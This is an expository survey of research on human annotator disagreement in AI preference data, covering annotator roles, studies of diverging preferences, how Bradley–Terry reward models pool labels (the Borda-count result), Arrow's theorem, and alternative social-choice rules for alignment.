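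Extension usually conflicts with evidence too. If an annotator thinks the designers are wrong about what is harmful, she can't both copy their judgement and report her own. Coyne makes an exception for designers who only want to track the facts or the community's views. They should recruit people who are good at that, even if those people have little else in common with them. The dosage case probably belongs here, since any sensible developer wants the response to give the right dose.

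Evidence and authority are the two roles that combine best. Coyne uses an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. An annotator could still feel torn between saying what she thinks is true and speaking for the people she represents.

Coyne names three ways a project can go wrong by confusing these roles. One is self-defeat, where parts of the project work against each other. For instance, Anthropic's researchers let their workers interpret "harmless" for themselves but also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which may have diluted the workers' judgement with the researchers' own. Coyne considers this case minor and possibly unavoidable.

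Fragmentation happens when the instructions are so vague that annotators have to choose their own roles. InstructGPT's annotators were supposed to ensure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. They also had to work out what the customer who wrote the prompt wanted. Pooling their labels may therefore mean averaging answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that fragmentation could partly explain the low agreement in many projects. He doesn't test the idea, but the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' control group is consistent with it.

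Ouyang and colleagues initially asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but they had to speculate too much about how customers would use it. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

Misattribution, the remaining failure Coyne describes, occurs when a developer's public account of the annotators' role doesn't match what the annotators did. Suppose a company says a representative panel chose how its chatbot behaves, but the company had removed panellists who disagreed with its staff. If the chatbot then causes harm, the panel seems to share the blame, although the company never gave up control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

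### Which role for which question

Coyne recommends breaking annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. Questions of factual accuracy, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, call for evidence. Deciding whether something is offensive requires evidence about the community's standards. He assigns questions of style, such as whether the tone should be excited or neutral, mainly to extension, because they have no correct answer and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products address people. If annotators know more than the designers about what customers like, he would add the evidence role.

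For political controversies, Coyne favours authority. He asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot refuses, because that choice raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This is his most contestable recommendation. A representative panel might be entitled to decide whether the chatbot answers, but its vote could not change who won.

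In the dosage case, Coyne's approach would replace the overall verdict with at least two questions. Someone with the relevant knowledge would judge which response gives a safe dose, and annotators applying the company's style would judge which has the better manner. The warm response would fail on safety but still be rated well for warmth, so the reward model would be less likely to learn to penalise warmth in general.

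The annotator who knows that the dose is unsafe but still ranks comfort higher could answer both questions correctly. She disagrees with the others about how much weight comfort should have against safety. Splitting the label makes this disagreement explicit but, as Coyne admits, doesn't resolve it. He suggests asking, as with the labels, whether the designers, people with relevant knowledge or representatives of the public should set the weights.

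Under this scheme, the three-to-two vote for the cheerful greeting could mean several things. If the greeting is a matter of house style, each vote is a guess about what the company wants, and the company can correct it. If the company wants whatever its customers like, the votes are a very small survey. Coyne treats cultural appropriateness of tone differently, as something that depends on the community's standards. An annotator can be wrong about the company's taste, the customers' or the community's, but that wouldn't make her wrong to enjoy the greeting.

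### When the parts don't add up to the verdict

Splitting a label this way seems to assume that the answers to the separate questions add up to the overall verdict people would have given. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a set of rules for forum comments. Each banned three features, so the pet code, for example, ruled out dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

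For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people said which of the three features each item had, without seeing the rule. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. If someone in the first group reported any of the features, the researchers counted that as a violation. Since the rule banned each of them, the two methods should have given the same result.

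People who judged directly whether something broke a rule found fewer violations than people who only reported its features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. About 38% of the meals received significantly different labels under the two methods, as did 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. People who had read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features, so a dog that one group called large might not seem large to people who knew that large dogs were banned.

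Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. It remained when they told people in the factual group about the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. It did not depend on whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features, or on whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, while misdescribing a photograph is only a factual error.

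The difference carried over into AI systems trained on the labels. Systems trained on the factual answers were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgements of the rules, and they found too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would have if the researchers had corrupted 20–40% of the training labels or thrown away 50–95% of the data.

It is hard to say which group was mistaken. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Balagopalan and colleagues take the direct judgements as their target, since the aim is to reproduce how people apply rules, but they leave open whether this is the right way to judge. A landlord who wrote the pet code might reply that the code bans large dogs and the lenient group failed to enforce it.

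The dosage question leaves little room for such leniency, because the packet gives a number. Words such as "misleading", "rude" and "dangerous" leave more room, as "large" does, and a developer who asks annotators about each quality separately may get harsher verdicts than people would give on the response as a whole. The experiment used yes-or-no judgements of single items, so it is unknown how large the effect would be when annotators compare chatbot responses. A developer could measure it by asking a second group of annotators for overall verdicts on some of the same responses.

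## What do annotators disagree about?

Disagreements over chatbot responses were once hard to study because public datasets either had one annotator per comparison or merged several people's labels before release. In the 2024 study *Diverging Preferences*, Michael Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels for comparisons that HelpSteer2's creators had removed because annotators disagreed too much.

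In MultiPref, four people labelled each of about 10,000 comparisons and could declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons. Three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They counted preferences as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons.

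The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted their causes into ten categories in four classes. One disagreement could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a description of a database server, or an imitation of its command prompt | 20% | 22% |
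| Response style | Length | Whether gold or silver makes a better gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
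| Refusals | Safety | Ways to discipline a pet physically: an objection, or a list | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | A sum in garbled spelling: a claim that it has no answer, or an attempt at one | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
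| Errors | Errors in the responses | Two algorithms for a problem in algebra, neither of which solves it | 14% | 24% |

These shares are rough. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 more disagreements from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. The test was strict, though, since they had to name exactly the same set of causes to count as agreeing. The shares also depend on the prompts. Some of the prompts in MultiPref came from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains why refusals caused so many more disagreements in MultiPref.

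### Taste, criteria or mistake

The researchers conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements. By their count, more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or different readings of an unclear prompt, though not all of these are matters of taste.

Disagreement over the bean poems is the most similar to disagreement over tone. An annotator who enjoys the rhythm of one poem has made no error, although she could have made one by overlooking a missing ingredient. Disagreement over format is often similar. Length is more mixed, because one person may find 356 words about necklaces tiresome, while another objects that half of them repeat the other half, which anyone can check.

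Disagreement about how complex a response should be looks more like a difference in criteria. The user who asked about Schrödinger's cat had overheard the phrase and wasn't sure what it meant. That is a reason to prefer the simpler explanation, and a physicist who chose the technical one might accept that reason. When a prompt is unclear, annotators may each be right under a different interpretation of it, and only the user can say which one they meant.

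Most disputes over refusals are also about criteria. One annotator thinks a chatbot should never advise on hitting pets, and another thinks it should answer what the user asked. Both can give reasons, but they have nothing like the packet to check. The garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", does have a correct answer, 20, so an annotator who agreed that it had none was probably mistaken.

The researchers call their last class "annotation errors", but it covers false or garbled content in the responses. Some annotators may have missed such an error, which is a mistake of fact, while others may have noticed it and thought it minor, which is a judgment. The scheme has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button or didn't read the responses. The study also couldn't find mistakes that every annotator made, because it covered only disagreements.

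The figures of 14% and 24% are therefore not estimates of how many labels are wrong, though later work sometimes treats them that way. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, which this classification cannot establish.

### Do reward models notice a split?

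The 2024 study also tested whether reward models can distinguish unanimous judgments from divided ones. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset in two ways, using either the majority label or every annotator's label as a separate example. On new comparisons, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher. A model that could make the distinction would assign a lower probability when annotators had split.

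On MultiPref, the model trained on majority verdicts gave the majority's choice an average of 79% when no annotator opposed it, 80% when preferences diverged, and 82% when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding figures were 75%, 72% and 73%, so they were lower when annotators disagreed, as they should be, but only slightly.

Training on every label lowered the MultiPref figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, which means the model became less confident about divided and undivided pairs alike. Opposing labels pull two scores together, which should have helped, but the model had not learned to recognise which new pairs would divide people.

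The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two scores could identify a pair as divisive. They measured this with AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Every standard reward model had an AUROC below 0.5, including two public models much larger than the researchers' own, while models that predicted a spread of scores reached between 0.55 and 0.65.

Developers often use language models as judges, and these models had the same weakness. The judge in the study picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons where annotators diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. When annotators were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured complying 68% of the time and refusing 18%. A company whose chatbot refused whenever some users thought a request unsafe would score lower, even though some annotators preferred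 refusals.

### Prompts with several good answers

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classifies comparisons along two dimensions of subjectivity: whether the prompt has a single correct answer or several, and whether the two responses differ noticeably or only paraphrase each other. The dosage and museum questions each have a single correct answer. The two responses to the dosage question differ, but both responses to the museum question give the correct answer, so they are close to paraphrases.

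To test whether these dimensions matter, the researchers took 150 comparisons from six datasets and asked three annotators to predict how many out of ten people would prefer each response. An annotator who preferred the first response could still predict that only two in ten would agree. The correlation between the average predictions and those of a widely used reward model was 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 with several.

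Paraphrases made almost no difference, even though the paper's abstract lists them as a weakness of reward models. The correlation was 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.64 for responses that differed. The human figures are three people's guesses about a population, so a real vote might have given different results.

When annotators must choose between near-identical responses, their labels can mean very little. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) allowed no ties because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. This partly worked, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had received equal helpfulness scores. In the other pairs, a divided vote may only mean that annotators had to pick one.

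### When people would accept either response

Forcing people to choose between responses can also make them seem to disagree more than they do. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and briefly explain why. The 107 prompts drew on topics from Malaysian online discussions, including religion, language and work, and three participants judged the responses to each prompt.

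The researchers illustrate their argument with the date of Malaysia's independence. One person may answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In a dataset that allows only one winner, one of these answers will count as inferior, although both are defensible.

Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases (70%) and exactly one in 28%. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority approval. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Selecting a single winner would discard the second response. Chua and colleagues call this discarded support "hidden consensus" and suggest that annotators who choose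 different responses may accept both.

This is plausible, especially for disputes about style, but the study did not observe it directly because participants never had to choose between responses. The 79% is also not very surprising, given that participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The instructions also told participants that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more responses.

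Even so, asking annotators which answers are acceptable would add information in both running cases. If all five accept both museum greetings, their three-to-two vote is a mild preference and hardly a conflict. In the dosage case, the two dissenters might reject the warm response, which would give the developer a reason to review it. But acceptance doesn't make an answer correct. If the three annotators who preferred the warm response believed that both doses were safe, they might accept both answers, and the dangerous one would become part of the hidden consensus.

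### From noise to information

Researchers in natural language processing long treated disagreement between annotators as noise. Xu and colleagues trace this attitude to early tasks such as labelling parts of speech, for which experts were expected to give the one right answer. Later projects asked large numbers of online workers, whose disagreements were harder to dismiss as carelessness, to identify things like hate speech. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty questioned the idea that every item has a single true label. In 2022, Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to misclicks and misread instructions.

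Annotator disagreement follows patterns, which is part of the case for taking it seriously. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that people's political and racial attitudes correlate with what they consider toxic, and that members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics. Carelessness alone would not produce such differences. But the patterns depend on the task, and demographic traits explain little of the disagreement when people judge how similar two words are.

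Knowing whether a disagreement is systematic or random does not tell us whether anyone is wrong. The academics may have misunderstood the slang, which would make their disagreement with the community both systematic and an error. Similarly, if everyone trained at one clinic had learned an outdated dose, their labels would consistently differ from other people's.

Xu and colleagues go further than most in arguing that datasets should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title), because it reflects the diversity of human values. They do not want to preserve annotation errors, but acknowledge that errors are hard to distinguish from real variation in practice.

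Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that some disagreement is still noise. They say that responses to a subjective task are not all equally valid, because tired or confused annotators make mistakes on those tasks too. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale according to how much reasonable disagreement they allow. If two people count the name "Susan" in a document and get different totals, somebody has miscounted. An ambiguous photograph allows some reasonable disagreement, and judging whether a remark is sexist allows more, because people have to draw on their own beliefs.

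They suggest running a small pilot to see whether clearer instructions resolve a disagreement, but warn against defining everything. They retell a story in which researchers classified television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as an action crime series. The annotators agreed closely, but few viewers would have grouped the two shows together.

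*HelpSteer2* provides some evidence that clearer rules reduce disagreement. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines and tightened quality checks. Clearer rules probably don't explain the whole rise, because the team also kept only the three labels that agreed most closely on each item and removed annotators who regularly disagreed with others.

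Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove noise without losing real differences between groups. They model each group as having its own correct label for an item, which annotators sometimes ignore and answer carelessly. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, older methods that assumed one correct label became less accurate about the minority's views as the groups diverged. The new method recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the closest older method.

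The simulated annotators behaved as the model assumed, which made the test easier than one on real data would be. The method also depends on grouping annotators by the traits that shape their preferences. If a liking for cheerful greetings has nothing to do with age, gender or region, an annotator whose taste differs from her group's will look careless.

### What discarding split votes removes

Many dataset builders still discard comparisons on which annotators disagree, for practical reasons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models spurious cues, such as text format. If half the annotators want brevity and half want detail, a reward model may learn to favor some other feature that happens to be more common in the winning responses.

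For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed 10% of comparisons because even the three closest labels were too far apart to estimate the "ground-truth preference" with confidence. They also left out the 22% whose average rounded to zero, arguing that these might add noise. Two slight votes for one response and one slight vote for the other average close enough to zero to be left out, so a two-to-one majority could disappear from the training data. For the later HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues published the pairs that averaged zero but did not train on them.

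The raw HelpSteer2-Preference labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Removing outlying labels and pairs on which annotators disagreed widely raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose labels averaged zero raised it to the published 0.878.

A reward model trained on the filtered data ranked first on RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, in October 2024. Every item in that test has one response designated as better, so a high score is good evidence that the model can pick the better response when there is one, but not of how it scores responses when people disagree about which is better.

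Discarding a pair that annotators disagree on removes any evidence that they want different things, so the reward model can't learn from it how to score similar pairs. It can also remove the only vote from someone who noticed an error. In the dosage case, the two votes for the safe answer are the developer's best clue that something is wrong with the other answer.

Xu and colleagues want dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels, as HelpSteer2's creators eventually did. Fang and colleagues later computed soft labels from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which they could not have done with majority verdicts alone. Xu and colleagues also point out that a divided court issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions. A developer who needs a single label for training could likewise keep the individual labels and ask the two dissenters what they had noticed about the dose.

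## What does pooling labels into one reward compute?

A voting rule turns many people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Bradley–Terry loss contains such a rule, because the trained model's scores rank the responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, argues that every training objective of this kind contains one.

Pooling labels into one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss comes close to computing the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda defended in the eighteenth century. Each voter gives an option one point for every rival she ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, a reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026),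 in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation behind the Bradley–Terry loss to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare all the pairs equally often, the shares who prefer each response are:

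| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

60% of annotators prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins the most comparisons in total and gets the highest reward. The scores that minimise the loss put B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

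This happens because raising a response's score reduces the loss if the model predicts too few wins for it, and increases the loss if it predicts too many. Training therefore settles where each response's predicted total wins match its actual total, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. B's predicted shares are 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to the required 1.4.

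The reinforcement learning that follows can magnify even a small reward gap like 0.31. In an idealised formula from Halpern and colleagues, this stage multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. If β is 10, the probability of B relative to A rises about 20-fold.

Whether B should win is debatable. Every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics reply that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

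The result changes if the developer reduces each pair to its majority verdict before training. A then wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The choice between soft labels and majority verdicts can determine which response the system learns to give.

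### What the Borda result assumes

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. They also add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a single best solution. Real projects don't meet these conditions. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, had only one annotator. The theorem is better read as describing a tendency than as predicting the result for any particular dataset.

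The winner depends heavily on which pairs annotators compare. If they had compared only A and B, A would have won. B wins only because the comparisons included C, which could just be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies like this, so a reward can depend on how often an answer appeared in slightly different words. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but somebody still has to decide which responses count as similar.

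Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer A falsely rank C above B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Switching to another voting rule doesn't remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule that accepts every set of rankings and always picks one winner from three or more possible winners will sometimes reward a false ranking, unless the winner is always the same annotator's top choice. Even a vote on pure taste can therefore contain false labels, because annotators can lie about what they like.

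Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. In their invented example, students rate a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The hidden context here is each student's income. It can also be the instructions an annotator received or the errors she made. The theorem applies to all of these, so a mistaken label enters the count in the same way as one that reflects a minority preference.

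### When majorities form a cycle

Majority preferences can also contradict one another even when each annotator's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, uses this pattern to explain a paradox that Condorcet published in 1785.

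When there is a cycle like this, no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair, and whichever response the developer picks, a majority would prefer another one. She can still choose by some other rule, and the cycle isn't evidence that any annotator was confused.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce the same pattern. To predict a two-thirds preference for one response over another, the model must score it about 0.69 higher. The three gaps from A to B to C and back to A would then add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the score where it began. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, as if everyone had been indifferent.

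How often cycles occur depends on how preferences vary. List explains that if every possible ranking is equally common, cycles become more likely as the numbers of voters and options grow, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The economist Duncan Black identified one case in which cycles can't occur. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. If the number of annotators is odd, the response preferred by the annotator with the median ideal length beats every other response. If annotators also care about tone and accuracy, there may be no single scale that fits all their preferences in this way.

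### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine the rankings of two or more people over three or more options. List sets out five conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
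- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all five conditions. Any four are possible together, so groups can still make collective choices without a dictator. Pairwise majority voting fails only the condition that the ranking be consistent. The Borda count fails only the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, as in the worked example, where the order of A and B depended on whether C was present.

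A reward model always produces a consistent ranking, because numbers can't form a cycle, so it has to break one of the other conditions of Arrow's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, or when the rule uses information about how strongly people feel, measured on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, while Sen argued that they can be justified in judging a society's welfare.

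### When one formula has to score everything

In the Borda result, each response can have any score. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text so that it can score responses no annotator has seen. The simplest version, a linear reward, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses spaced along a line. If the line represents length, a linear reward can rank the responses from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, but it can't produce any of the other four possible rankings. It therefore can't put the medium response first, even if every annotator does.

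*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) sets that problem aside by assuming that, for each annotator, some set of weights reproduces their ranking. It then tests reward learning against two axioms, which are basic conditions a fair voting rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever the features allow such a ranking.

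They proved that linear rewards trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both. The violation of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because when all annotators agree on a pair, any one annotator's weights would rank it correctly. Halpern and colleagues explain that training has to fit one set of weights to all the comparisons at once. If most comparisons depend on length and formality, the weights that fit them best may reverse a pair on which everyone agreed.

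Training on majority verdicts alone can secure majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule limited to those verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality. The features sometimes force a rule to go against some majority, and the verdicts don't show which majorities were unanimous. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also uses unanimous preferences and satisfies both majority consistency and Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers responses in order of how many majority contests they win and picks the first that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference.

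More flexible formulas don't necessarily help. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that rewards built from polynomials of limited degree can fail in the same ways. Pareto optimality does hold if the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which responses can differ, but that requires the developer to control the sampling.

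These proofs show that violations can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from real labels. Their method adds a separate correction to each response's linear score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If the majorities form cycles, it ignores enough majority verdicts to break them, but never a unanimous one. A new response has no correction, so a deployed system can use only the linear score's weights. A second version therefore also penalises the weights for each comparison they get wrong. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the weights from this version produced 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward, so about five in six remained.

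Dong and colleagues ask whether describing each response in more detail would solve the problem. They divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the description gains detail. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, and it tends to grow because added detail can reveal new cycles in the preferences. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes and sushi, the total avoidable error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

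The higher totals probably reflect how the researchers fitted the scores, and they don't show that detail itself is harmful. A richer description that keeps the distinctions in a coarser one can reproduce any scores the coarser one allows, so the best possible fit can't get worse. But the result shows that better features can't remove disagreement between people, since even a perfect description leaves a cycle in place.

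### Other rules

Several proposals replace the single pooled reward or change how developers use it, and they differ on whose preferences should count and how.

| Approach | Input | Rule | Output | Value choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries and Nash methods | The share who prefer each response in every pair | Choose the mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average | A probability for each response | Majorities decide, and chance settles cycles |
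| Protecting the worst-off group | Each group's satisfaction, on a common scale | Choose the response that is best for its least satisfied group | One response or policy for everyone | The worst-off group takes priority over larger gains to others |
| Distributional or variance-aware rewards | Preference labels, sometimes with ratings of single responses | Fit a range of scores to each response | An average score and its spread | How much to penalise a response that divides people |
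| Chosen juries | Predicted rankings from selected people | Apply a stated voting rule | One winner for each prompt | Who sits on the jury and how they vote |
| Personal reward models | Labels linked to individual annotators | Fit separate weights for each person | A different reward for each person | Each user's own preferences decide what she gets |

In the worked example, a maximal lottery always picks response A, because A beats both rivals. In the three-way cycle, it picks each response a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback extends this approach to a language model by training it against versions of itself. The method uses a model of people's pairwise preferences to determine which response wins each contest, and aims for a system that no rival could beat more than half the time.

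Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that favours Nash learning. It compares people's average satisfaction under each method with the best possible average. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning has essentially the smallest worst-case loss of any method that sees only one anonymous comparison per annotator. When choices respond sharply to small differences, the worst case for ordinary reward learning is at least about twice as bad. But the theorem is about average satisfaction, so it guarantees nothing for the 40% in the worked example, who always get the response they like least.

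A rule that protects the worst-off group would probably choose B there. If an annotator's first choice is worth 2 points to her, her second 1 and her last 0, the less satisfied group gets 1 point from B and 0 from A or C. In the Pell Grant example, such a rule could keep information that matters a great deal to a minority. But applying it requires knowing how much each group gains or loses, which Sen found missing from votes.

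Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first response. One comparison per annotator can't reveal which response that is, because indifference and polarisation can produce the same votes. In some simplified models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what kinds of preferences the population contains, but someone still has to define the groups.

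Distributional methods keep some of the disagreement that a single score leaves out. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested theirs on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected responses on which the two goals conflicted, even though its training data didn't show which goal each label was for. Lowering the scores of these responses made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

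The spread of a response's scores is hard to learn from comparisons alone. In the version Fang and colleagues study, doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, the predicted preference is 76% whether two responses' average scores differ by 1 and their standard deviations are both 1, or the averages differ by 2 and the standard deviations are both 2. They solve this with anchors, which are extra labels that record whether each response passes a low and a high quality threshold. In their experiments the anchors came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the measured spread partly depends on those models' outputs.

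Choosing whose predicted votes count is often called jury learning. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds a personal reward model for each potential juror from a small set of shared components. A language model writes several answers, the jurors' models rank them, and a voting rule picks one. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place rankings. She uses it because adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the result. Her trial used simulated annotators with sixteenth-, twentieth- and twenty-first-century values. It shows that both the jury's membership and the voting rule can change the outcome, but it does not show how well the models would predict real jurors.

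If each user has a personal reward model, nobody has to settle the disagreement. In the worked example, 60% of users get A and the rest get B. A personal model can need little data from each user, since research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights on the shared components. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

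### The case for choosing a rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should make these choices deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They say ordinary reward learning already combines people's preferences, but in an opaque or flawed way. They expect a principled process to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect more accurate feedback on factual questions, because votes can sometimes help a group find the truth.

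Besides choosing a voting rule, they propose that developers ask who a system will affect and how to choose people to represent them, perhaps by borrowing from citizens' assemblies. Developers should also consider what people vote on, which could be general principles instead of individual responses. For a controversial question, a rule that selects several winners could produce a list of the main answers.

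In one of their examples, each of three options wins under a different reasonable rule. Twenty-three voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. C wins under the Borda count, and A wins under instant runoff. B wins under ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, the one for A over B.

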